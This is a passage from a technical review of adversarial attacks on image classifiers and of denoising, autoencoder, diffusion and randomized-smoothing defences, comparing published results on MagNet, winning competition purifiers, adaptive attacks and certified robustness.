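| Same type, size 25 | 0.519 | 0.526 | 0.854 |
| From an image generator (NAG) | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.840 |
| From singular vectors | 0.815 | 0.732 | 0.914 |

By the same conversion, increasing the size from 10 to 15 cut accuracy on perturbed images from about 87% of the clean value to about 21%. Against the singular-vector patterns, the rectifying network was worse than no defence. An attacker computes these patterns by finding the one that most disturbs an early layer of the classifier, and Co and colleagues note that they look more like procedural noise than other universal perturbations do. Feature repair avoided this failure even though it was also trained only on the first type at size 10, so a narrow training set doesn't always lead to it.

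*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes a similar failure on GoogLeNet. The rectifying network reduced the share of changed predictions from 78.5% to 21.4% for the type of perturbation it had trained on, but only from 83.5% to 52.5% for a new type. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduced the share for the new type to 22.3%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by more than nine percentage points, compared with less than one for the rectifying network.

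Borkar and colleagues also tested Liao and colleagues' U-Net, the purifier that won the 2017 competition, in front of ResNet-152. It raised the restoration score from 0.671 to 0.932 for one universal attack, but only from 0.640 to 0.663 for another. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports that a universal pattern meant to protect photographs from AI editing also remains highly effective after diffusion-based purification.

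### Smooth attacks on the competition's winning purifier

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) found in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* that the same U-Net gave no measurable protection against smooth perturbations. They used a discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. In one setting, they limited the attack to the lowest 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 frequencies, about 18% of the total. Within that range, the attack followed the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier. They then passed the images through each of the competition's top four purifiers, which the attack had not taken into account.

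With changes of up to 16 levels, the low-frequency attack fooled the classifier as often with the U-Net in front as without it. The same was true when the attacker aimed for one particular wrong class with changes of up to 32 levels. The other three purifiers, including a median filter, also gave almost no protection. All four had worked much better against unrestricted perturbations.

Sharma and colleagues also restricted the attack to the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies. These versions were all less effective, so the original attack succeeded because it used low frequencies, not because it searched a smaller space. Its success is strong evidence against the purifiers because it was designed without knowledge of them. The result also agrees with the Wiener filter calculation, in which low frequencies pass almost unchanged.

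The experiment has two important limits. The smooth perturbations were visible at 16 levels, although Sharma and colleagues found perturbations of the same size imperceptible when their frequency was not restricted. Restricting the attack to low frequencies also made it less effective against an ordinary classifier with no purifier, so the advantage of low-frequency attacks depends on a defence that already works against finer patterns.

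*On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020) separated adversarial perturbations into high and low frequencies and deleted each part in turn. Accuracy improved most, to as much as 72%, when both parts were treated, so removing only one is not enough. The experiment deleted parts of a known perturbation, which is easier than separating an unknown one from the image, as a purifier must.

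### Trade-offs between fine and broad patterns

Training that protects a classifier from fine noise can make it worse at handling broad changes. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier. One added Gaussian noise to the training images, and another put a low-pass filter in front of the classifier during training and testing. A third, AutoAugment, applied a mixture of image transformations. The table gives accuracy for each kind of corruption, averaged over five levels of severity.

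| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise in training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by almost 25 percentage points on images with shot noise, the grain caused by the random arrival of light, and lowered it by about as much on images with reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the classifier learning to ignore fine patterns and rely more on broad ones, which fog and contrast changes alter.

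Of these methods, the low-pass filter is the most similar to a purifier, and it shows the same trade-off. Retraining a classifier behind a denoiser could have a similar effect if the denoiser removes mostly fine detail, but Yin and colleagues did not test a denoiser.

Yin and colleagues added smooth "fog noise" to the training images. This noise had the same typical strength as fog at each frequency, but its waves were combined at random. Training on it reduced accuracy on the heaviest real fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though the classifier became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. They suggest that a classifier can learn to ignore fine patterns more easily than broad ones because most of the content of natural images is at low frequencies.

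Coarse noise helped Kascenas and colleagues' denoiser find lesions, but that network was trained to reproduce the original image and could learn how healthy tissue should look, whereas Yin and colleagues' classifier was trained only to predict a label. The two experiments also tested very different changes, so success with coarse noise in brain scans does not guarantee that smooth training noise will protect a purifier against every smooth perturbation.

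Their measurements also explain why purifiers that remove only high frequencies fail against a determined attacker. A standard classifier was vulnerable at all but the very lowest frequencies, so an attacker blocked at high frequencies can search for a perturbation at lower ones. On ImageNet, adding a single well-chosen wave reduced accuracy to below 10% while leaving the content recognisable.

### Blur, occlusion and distortion

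Some attacks do not add a pattern at all. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, write a perturbed image as f(x, ε), where f is a type of change and ε its parameters. They study three types besides the usual x + ε:

- Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted combination of its neighbours, and the attacker chooses the weights.
- Occlusion covers part of the image with a patch, and the attacker chooses its pattern.
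- Distortion moves pixels by small distances, and the attacker chooses a direction and distance for each.

Any change to an image can be written as an additive perturbation, but the size of that perturbation may be misleading. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes every pixel along it by the full range from black to white, although a viewer would hardly notice. A convolutional denoiser is also unlikely to move the edge back, because its layers process a shifted patch much like the original one, and training with additive noise includes no examples of shifts being corrected.

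Nan and colleagues tested two purifiers based on diffusion models. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it, while LM adjusts the image to make it more probable under the model. The table gives accuracy under attack on 512 pictures of traffic signs.

| Attack | No purifier | DiffPure | LM | NAPPure, type known | NAPPure, four types considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, up to 24 levels | 3.1% | 60.7% | 79.1% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
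| Blur | 57.4% | 61.5% | 53.3% | 86.9% | 76.2% |
| Occlusion | 13.7% | 46.3% | 13.7% | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| Distortion | 1.6% | 21.9% | 8.8% | 51.4% | 37.4% |

LM was the better of the two against additive perturbations but gave no benefit against blur or occlusion. The rows differ in difficulty, as the column without a purifier shows, so the drop between rows doesn't measure the effect of attack type alone. LM's improvement over no purifier is more informative, and it falls from 76 percentage points under the additive attack to seven under distortion.

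NAPPure estimates the clean image and the parameters of the change together. Starting from the attacked image x′ and no change, it takes 500 steps to lower

‖D(x + n) − x‖² + a φ(ε) + b ‖x′ − f(x, ε)‖²

where D is a diffusion model's denoiser, n is Gaussian noise, and a and b are weights. The first term favours natural-looking images, the second penalises large changes, and the third requires the estimated image and change to reproduce what the purifier received. For a distorted sign, the method can therefore explain a bent edge as a straight edge plus a movement of pixels, which a purifier that only subtracts noise cannot do.

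NAPPure needs a formula for the type of change. The last column shows a version that combines all four types and estimates how much of each is present, so the defender doesn't need to know which one the attacker used. It scores 11 to 17 percentage points lower on this dataset but still beats DiffPure in every row. The attacker had full knowledge of each defence, but computing useful gradients through 500 optimisation steps is difficult, so a stronger attack might lower NAPPure's scores. Nan and colleagues always placed the patch at the centre of the image and did not test a convolutional autoencoder.

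## Tests in which the attacker targets the autoencoder

In most of the tests so far, the attacker ignored the purifier. The chain rule gives the gradient that an adaptive attacker follows through the purifier P and the classifier C together:

∇ₓL(C(P(x)), y) = Jᵀ ∇ᵤL(C(u), y), with u = P(x)

Here L is the classifier's loss, y is the true label and J is the purifier's Jacobian. The factor Jᵀ gives more weight in the attack to directions that the purifier keeps or amplifies.

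In 2014, Gu and Rigazio had attacked networks that combine an autoencoder with a classifier. Meng and Chen accepted that any imperfect combined classifier must have adversarial examples. When they attacked MagNet's reformer using its weights, the classifier mislabelled every adversarial image. They hoped to make such images hard to find by keeping the weights secret.

### MagNet's eight autoencoders

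The idea came from cryptography, where security depends on a secret key. Meng and Chen proposed training many autoencoders and picking one at random at run time. For CIFAR-10 they trained eight of the same design, first separately and then together with the loss

Σᵢ MSE(x, Pᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(Pᵢ(x), P̄(x))

where P̄(x) is the average of the eight outputs and α = 0.2. The first sum penalises poor reconstruction, and the second rewards autoencoders whose outputs differ from the average.

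They then ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the classifier combined with each autoencoder in turn. The published attack could handle only one network, so they removed MagNet's detectors. They also set the attack's confidence to zero, because MagNet relies on the detectors to stop high-confidence attacks.

| Autoencoder in use during the test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The one attacked | 0.0% to 0.1% |
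| One of the other seven | 90.5% to 94.1% |
| Chosen at random from all eight | 80.3% to 81.7% |

The last row follows from the other two, since seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%. The random choice helps only when it picks an autoencoder other than the one the attacker used. The scores in the middle row are higher than the 89% accuracy on clean images, perhaps because the attack used only images that the classifier had originally classified correctly.

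Meng and Chen reasoned that if attackers could not predict which autoencoder the defence would use, they would have to fool every one in the collection, and that a larger collection would make this harder. Meng and Chen did not test an attack that tried to fool the whole collection.

### An attack on 32 copies at once

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tried it without using the defender's weights. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for a single perturbed image x′ that would fool all of them, by minimising

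‖x′ − x‖² + c Σⱼ ℓ(Pⱼ(x′)) + d Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

The first term keeps the change to the image small. The loss ℓ falls as the classifier, given the image purified by copy j, moves towards a chosen wrong class. The last sum penalises any detector score Dⱼ above its rejection threshold τⱼ. As a safety margin, the attackers made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, so that they rejected 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%.

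They then tested the images on a MagNet that used 16 different autoencoders.

| Images | Defence | Attack success | Mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| Digits | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

With MagNet in place, the attacker needed perturbations 37% larger on digits and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. That is a measurable gain, but a perturbation of 0.45 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about two grey levels out of 255. The attacker also had a harder goal than in Meng and Chen's test, because the attack had to produce a specific wrong class chosen at random.

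Carlini and Wagner trained their own MagNet networks rather than using the ones Meng and Chen had tested, and for CIFAR-10 they had to rebuild the defence from the published description. They also raised the attack's confidence from 0 to 1, which helps perturbations carry over to other networks, but did not measure how much this change contributed to the attack's success.

### Why diversity failed

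A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose the gradient through each autoencoder is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, with the private parts at right angles to one another and to the shared part. A perturbation of length 1 along one autoencoder's gradient shifts the score by √10 ≈ 3.2 when that autoencoder is in use, but by only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 when another is.

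An attacker can find weaknesses that the autoencoders share by attacking many copies at once. Averaging the gradients of 32 autoencoders reduces the private component to a length of 3/√32 = 0.53 and leaves the shared component unchanged. A perturbation of length 1 along this average shifts the score by 0.88 for an autoencoder that the attacker has never seen, almost three times as much as before.

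The analogy with cryptographic keys fails for the same reason. One key should give no information about another, but autoencoders trained on the same data for the same task learn similar functions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that even two denoisers trained on separate sets of faces learned similar functions.

Attacks on image denoisers without a classifier also suggest that separately trained networks share weaknesses. In *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023) started from a noisy picture and searched for a small added perturbation that maximised the squared error of the denoised result. In their example, the PSNR of DnCNN's output fell by more than four decibels, which means the squared error rose to more than two and a half times its previous value. The perturbation looked random and barely changed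 the distribution of the noise, so a network trained to remove Gaussian noise can fail on noise that closely resembles it.

Ning and colleagues compared eleven denoising methods of several different designs, and almost the same perturbed images fooled all of them. BM3D, which does not learn from training images, showed some resistance. *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* (2024) argues that the attacks must transfer because the networks are similar, since the same kind of attack usually transfers poorly between classifiers. This fits the mathematics of denoising, because networks trained with squared error on the same noise all approximate the same conditional mean.

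Perturbations transfer between large autoencoders too. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) studies detectors that use an autoencoder's reconstruction of an image to judge whether it is AI-generated. An attack on one image generator's autoencoder also worked against detectors built on two other autoencoders. For neural image compression, *NIC-RobustBench* (2025) reports strong transfer between versions of the same codec with different compression levels, and some transfer between different codecs.

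Attacks may transfer between defences even without similar training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed an attack through one diffusion-based purifier and tested it on eight others, including a simple averaging filter and JPEG compression. With changes of up to 4 levels out of 255, it succeeded on an average of 79% of images across the eight, compared with 16% for an attack computed on the classifier alone. (Their average of 80.4% also includes the undefended classifier.) They warn that switching at random between defences may therefore fail. None of the purifiers was a convolutional autoencoder, and all of them protected the same classifier, which the attacker knew.

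The choice of copy still matters. When Wang and colleagues computed the attack through the averaging filter instead, it succeeded on only 7% of images against DiffPure. In audio, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that inaudible attacks did not transfer between speech denoisers, or even between three versions of the same one. Earlier work found that audible perturbations could transfer, so the requirement that the attack be inaudible may explain the difference. Image denoisers often share weaknesses, but a defender or attacker would have to check for them in each case.

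### The competition winner under direct attack

Liao and colleagues released the code and weights of the U-Net that won the 2017 competition, so an attacker could target it directly instead of using a copy. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary projected gradient descent on the U-Net and classifier together. Changes of up to 4 levels per pixel reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. The attack could also make the classifier output any wrong class they chose, with 100% success. In Liao and colleagues' own tests, the system was still 69.2% accurate under attacks four times as large that were made without knowledge of the U-Net.

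Liao and colleagues computed all their training attacks without the U-Net in place, so they never trained it on perturbations designed to exploit its weaknesses.

The winning defence also did badly against unaware attacks under stricter scoring. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, tested it against the five best attacks from the 2017 competition, with changes of up to 32 levels. They counted an image as correct only if the defence classified all five attacked versions correctly. Its accuracy was 0.04%, rising to 13.4% without the two most damaging attacks. An average over many attacks can hide that almost every image is misclassified under at least one of them.

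A purifier without a usable gradient is not much harder to attack. Athalye and Carlini also studied Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result. The replacement step is not differentiable, so they used an approximation that Athalye had helped to develop. A common form of this approximation runs the real purifier forwards but calculates the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. This works when a purifier changes most images only slightly. The attack also reduced Pixel Deflection's accuracy to 0%.

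### A purifier that made the perturbation larger

APE-GAN is a purifier trained on one-step adversarial images, alongside a second network that learns to distinguish its output from clean images. Carlini and Wagner attacked the purifier and classifier as one network and succeeded on every image. The defence increased the mean L2 size of the perturbation they needed from 2.04 to 2.17 on digits and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

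They also found that purifying the attacked images with APE-GAN moved them further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. Faint lines in the attacked images became more pronounced.

An adaptive attack can do this by using directions that the purifier's Jacobian stretches. The increase to 5.8 measures amplification only roughly, because Carlini and Wagner compared the purified images with the originals, and that distance also includes any detail that APE-GAN loses on clean images. They don't say which dataset the two distances come from, and both are larger than the average sizes they report for successful attacks. The faint lines that grew stronger are better evidence that the network amplified part of the perturbation.

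### Noise in training and in the latent

Some autoencoders resist direct attack better than others. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Defense Mechanisms based on AutoEncoder Reconstructions*, Hlihor, Volpi and Malagò compared six types on images of digits, clothes and Belgian traffic signs. Three were ordinary autoencoders and three were variational, in which the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each latent value and the decoder receives a random draw. In each group, one network was trained with clean images as targets, one with a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian, and one with neither.

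The attacker knew all the weights and could change each pixel only up to a fixed limit. Training with clean targets made the ordinary autoencoder clearly more robust on digits and clothes, and did the same for the variational autoencoder on digits. Heavier noise in the training images also helped. The Jacobian penalty had mixed effects, even though the denoising loss contains a similar penalty when the noise is small. Both penalties reduce the network's average response over many directions, but an attacker needs only one direction in which the response remains large.

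Increasing the random spread of the latent code helped against large perturbations but reduced accuracy on clean images. The attack ran for only 100 steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000, so a longer attack might have lowered all the scores. Hlihor and colleagues also note that their datasets were relatively easy. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of which designs are more robust than of how robust each one is.

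### When a weak gradient looks like robustness

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the gradient contains too little information to guide the attacker. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's Jacobian. If a layer shrinks changes in certain directions almost to zero, the gradient along those directions almost vanishes, and the attacker's search may stop far from the worst perturbation.

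Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, showed that this had made some autoencoders look more robust than they were. Earlier attacks maximised the change in the autoencoder's output, called δ* here, or the change in its latent. The new attack maximises δ* multiplied by the sum of the changes δₖ in the intermediate layers. Its gradient is

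(Σₖ δₖ) ∇δ* + δ* Σₖ ∇δₖ

If ∇δ* fades on its way back through the network, the second term can still direct the search through the earlier layers.

One study tested a new attack on five autoencoders, looking for a single perturbation that would damage the reconstruction of many images. In NVAE, a deep variational autoencoder, many layers shrink their input almost to zero along some directions. The new attack caused 38% to 57% more distortion on NVAE than earlier attacks did. On two networks without such layers, it did about as well as the best earlier attack. Its advantage on NVAE reached 102% when the study added a defence that corrects the latent representation and adapted both attacks to that defence.

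These autoencoders are much larger than MagNet's, and the study used no classifier. But its results give a reason to doubt robustness claims based on a single gradient attack, especially for deep purifiers.

### Whether the attacker must know the defence

Not every attacker can target the purifier. Someone might prepare images against a popular public classifier and send them to many services without knowing what purifier, if any, they use. A test with an unaware attacker measures protection in that situation. The 2018 version of the competition was similar, because defenders faced 48 attacks from other entrants.

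Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present and try to get around it. Many published defences already withstand attackers who are unaware of them, so passing such a test does little to distinguish a good defence.

The grey-box setting is more realistic, because companies often keep their weights private. MagNet's failure shows that this secrecy is not enough when an attacker knows the design and training data and has the compute to train copies, which takes little for small convolutional autoencoders. Secrecy may protect better if the training data are private or the attacker can't find out what kind of purifier the system uses, but the defence then depends on information that could leak.

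### Training the autoencoder against attacks on itself

A stronger reply is to change the training. Adversarial training normally uses new attacks, computed against the current classifier at every step. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, kept the classifier fixed and trained only the purifier in this way. They looked for the weights φ of the purifier P that minimise the average of

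max over δ of L(C(P_φ(x + δ)), y) + λ D(P_φ(x), x)

The maximum is over perturbations within the size limit. The second term, with weight λ, penalises the purifier for changing clean images. As the purifier improves, the attack adapts to it, which did not happen when Liao and colleagues trained their U-Net.

On digits, Li and colleagues compared the result with their own version of Liao and colleagues' method, with Defense-GAN and with an adversarially trained classifier. The attacker knew every weight and could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

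| Defence | Clean images | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues' method | 98.3% | 57.1% | 1.3% |
| Defense-GAN | 92.2% | 87.8% | 44.0% |
| Adversarially trained autoencoder | 99.1% | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 99.5% | 98.0% | 97.2% |

The trained autoencoder could also protect classifiers that were not used in its training. It kept three other convolutional classifiers 88% to 91% accurate under projected gradient descent, and a fully connected one 72% accurate. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised the fully connected classifier's accuracy to 85%. A defender can therefore do the computationally heavy training once and reuse the autoencoder with other classifiers.

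CIFAR-10 was much harder. The autoencoder, now a U-Net, reduced accuracy on clean images from 89.2% to 63.5%. The system was 43.6% accurate under projected gradient descent, while the adversarially trained classifier reached 48.2% and lost less accuracy on clean images.

### Denoising or adversarial training

These networks are denoisers only in a loose sense. For digits, Li and colleagues set λ to zero, which removed the reconstruction term from the loss. The bottleneck held 1,568 numbers, twice as many as the image, so it did not force compression. Training taught the autoencoder to produce whatever output made the classifier give the right answer, much as if it were extra layers at the front of the classifier.

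Separating the effects requires comparing adversarially trained systems with and without a denoiser. Lamb and colleagues (Fortified Networks) and Xie and colleagues (feature-denoising networks) both make this comparison. They place denoising steps between the classifier's layers and train the whole system on attacks. The table also includes results from Li and colleagues, who trained the autoencoder instead of the classifier. All the attacks use projected gradient descent, and the attacker knows the weights.

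| Test | Adversarial training without a denoiser | With a denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues, digits | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| Xie and colleagues, ImageNet, 10 steps | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| Xie and colleagues, ImageNet, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% |
| Li and colleagues, digits | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 43.6% |

Adding a denoiser to an adversarially trained classifier improved robustness by 1 to 3.5 percentage points. Adversarially training the autoencoder instead of the classifier reduced it by 2 to 5 points. Most of the robustness therefore comes from training on adaptive attacks.

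The gains are not all due to denoising. On digits under a one-step attack, Lamb and colleagues reached 98.0% with their full method and 96.4% with adversarial training alone. When they trained the inserted autoencoders only to reconstruct features with Gaussian noise, and not to clean up adversarial features, the score was 96.5%, so ordinary denoising added almost nothing. A small change to the nonlinear function in every layer raised plain adversarial training to 99.2%, higher than the fortified network in that comparison, and they concluded that their baseline had been too weak.

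The evidence from Xie and colleagues is stronger. Their best denoising step replaces each feature with a weighted average of similar features from the whole image. Four blocks with this step did better than four ordinary blocks of layers and better than the same blocks without the denoising operation, so the extra weights alone can't explain the gain. But each block also contains a small convolution that recombines the denoised features before they are added to the originals, which lets the network learn how much of the denoised result to use. Without this convolution, accuracy after ten attack steps was 52.1%, no better than with no blocks at all.

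These blocks also differ from a purifier in front of the classifier in that they work on features, are trained together with the classifier, and average over the whole image. Simple averaging over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood helped against attackers who knew the weights, but it did no better than blocks without denoising against the five competition attacks.

### How to test a purifier

Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence should attack the complete system with all weights known before claiming robustness. If the claim is only that the system is robust while its weights are secret, the attacker should train copies of that defence rather than just transfer attacks from an unprotected classifier.

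The attack also needs to be strong enough for its failure to mean something. Lamb and colleagues list several signs that a defence is hindering the search instead of resisting the perturbations:

- Knowing the weights makes the attack less successful.
- Many small steps do less damage than one large step.
- An attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some images.

Their CIFAR-10 results give another reason for caution. Adversarially trained networks were 79.3% accurate under one-step attacks of size 0.03 and 79.6% accurate under attacks of size 0.3. Perturbations ten times as large should be much harder to resist, so the one-step attacks were probably far from the worst case.

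The third sign appears in the results of Li and colleagues. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, their autoencoder remained 82.7% accurate on digits, and the adversarially trained classifier remained 93.0% accurate. The attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Li and colleagues give no upper limit on the size of that change. Without a limit, an attacker can turn any digit into another, so the search must have stopped too early.

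Longer attacks can also lower accuracy. In tests by Xie and colleagues, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 42.6% as the attack was extended from 10 to 2,000 steps, with little further drop after the first 1,000. Li and colleagues used only 40 steps on digits and 10 on CIFAR-10, so their scores may be too high.

If a purifier makes random choices, a gradient computed from one run may only help the attack on that run. Wang and colleagues averaged the loss over several runs at each step, so that the attack would work on most runs. Success also has to be repeatable, so when Athalye and Carlini tested the random defence Pixel Deflection, they counted an attack that aimed for a particular class as successful only if it produced that class in at least nine runs out of ten.

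## Later denoising defences: certified smoothing and diffusion purification

A purifier trained on Gaussian noise has to handle adversarial perturbations, which are very unlike that noise. Two newer defences reduce this mismatch by adding Gaussian noise to every incoming image, so that the denoiser works on the kind of noise it was trained on. Randomised smoothing does this many times for each image, takes a vote over the resulting predictions, and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Diffusion purification usually adds noise once and has no guarantee, so the evidence for it is how well it performs against the attacks researchers have tried.

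### A vote over noisy copies

Smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 size below

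R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change g's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian value falls with probability p. If σ is 0.25 and f gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and R = 0.58.

The formula is easiest to derive for a flat decision boundary at distance R from x. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy therefore stays on the same side as x with probability Φ(R/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for R gives the formula. A perturbation of length R straight towards the boundary moves x onto it, and the vote then splits evenly.

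Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers with the same p, the one that a given perturbation fools most easily has a flat boundary perpendicular to that perturbation. They also prove that p alone can't justify a guarantee for any region larger than the certified one.

The theorem requires nothing of f, so f can be a network of any size with a purifier in front of it. It also covers every perturbation within the radius, including stripes, blotches and patterns that an attacker computes with full knowledge of the weights. Testing with a particular attack can't establish this, because it gives only an upper limit on the defence's accuracy, which a better attack might lower. The certificate provides a lower limit.

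### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a cautious lower estimate of p, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Certifying each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

Classifying without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but g returned no answer for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it returned no answer for 1%. An attacker can make g return no answer often by pushing the vote towards an even split, even with a perturbation slightly smaller than R.

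Sampling also limits the radius. If the classifier gives all n copies the same label, the highest lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, the defender can't certify a radius above 0.95, however robust the classifier is. A larger σ raises the limit, but the noise hides more of the image.

### A convolutional denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

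Smoothing works only if f can classify very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left an existing classifier unchanged and put a convolutional denoiser in front of it. They used two standard designs, DnCNN and MemNet, and trained a separate denoiser for each noise level.

Unlike MagNet's denoiser, this one only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender has just added, and it need not detect adversarial perturbations. If it removes the noise badly, p falls and the certified radius shrinks, but the smaller guarantee is still valid. Salman and colleagues describe this approach as turning adversarial defence into Gaussian denoising.

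They trained some denoisers with squared error and others with a "stability" loss, which penalises a denoiser when the classifier's prediction on the denoised image differs from its prediction on the clean one. On CIFAR-10, training with the stability loss from the start gave the highest certified accuracy. Liao and colleagues had also found that a loss on the classifier's output worked better than a loss on pixels.

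The stability loss needs gradients from the classifier, which a customer of a commercial service doesn't have. Salman and colleagues therefore also trained denoisers with other classifiers as stand-ins, and used this approach to protect four commercial services. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

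| L2 radius | Fixed classifier, no denoiser | Denoiser trained with stand-ins | Denoiser trained with the classifier itself | Classifier trained on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 19% | 20% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

The denoiser made certification possible for a classifier that was almost useless under noise, but training the classifier itself on noise still worked much better, particularly at larger radii. Training the denoiser with stand-in classifiers instead of the protected one lowered certified accuracy by only one or two percentage points, so a defender hardly needs the protected classifier's weights.

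### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Two years later, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the small convolutional denoiser with a large diffusion model that others had already trained to generate images. During training, a diffusion model receives images of the form

√α x + √(1 − α) n

where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and α sets how much of the image remains. Dividing by √α gives x plus noise of variance (1 − α)/α. To use the model for smoothing, the defender chooses the step at which this variance equals σ². For σ = 0.5, that step has α = 0.8.

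For certification, Carlini and colleagues used only one of the model's many denoising steps, in which the network estimates the clean image directly. Standard classifiers were more accurate on these estimates than on the results of the full process. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step has all the available information about the image, and that later steps add fresh noise and can only destroy some of that information. The full process also has to invent missing details, which may belong to the wrong class. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also warns that errors accumulate over repeated steps.

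The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Its last column shows the best result at each radius among the other methods that Carlini and colleagues list, most of which train the classifier specially for smoothing.

| L2 radius | Convolutional denoiser, 2020 | Diffusion model, 2022 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 38.1% | 39.8% |
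| 2.0 | – | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | – | 13.1% | 23.4% |

By these figures, Carlini and colleagues' method leads only at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, although they say it is the best up to a radius of 2. The weak result at 3.0 may be partly due to sampling. They drew 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph, which at 99.9% confidence limits the radius to about 3.2σ. Their largest σ was 1.0, so certifying a radius of 3.0 required almost all the copies to receive the same label.

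The better denoiser explains only part of the rise from 33% to 71.1%. Carlini and colleagues also trained their models on extra data and used a much stronger classifier, BEiT, which has 305 million weights and is 88.6% accurate on clean photographs. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model, again with a stronger classifier, raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 41% to 63.0%. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised that accuracy to 65.5%.

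### Perturbations outside the guarantee

The certified radii are small when spread over a whole image. A 224 × 224 colour photograph holds 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388. If a perturbation changes every number equally, an L2 radius of 0.5 allows each to change by 0.5/388, or about a third of one grey level out of 255. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small. A radius of 3.0 allows a change of about two grey levels.

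Changes concentrated in fewer pixels can be larger. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an L2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

A pattern that changes every number by 16 levels, the limit in Co and colleagues' tests with procedural noise, has an L2 size of

(16/255) × 388 ≈ 24

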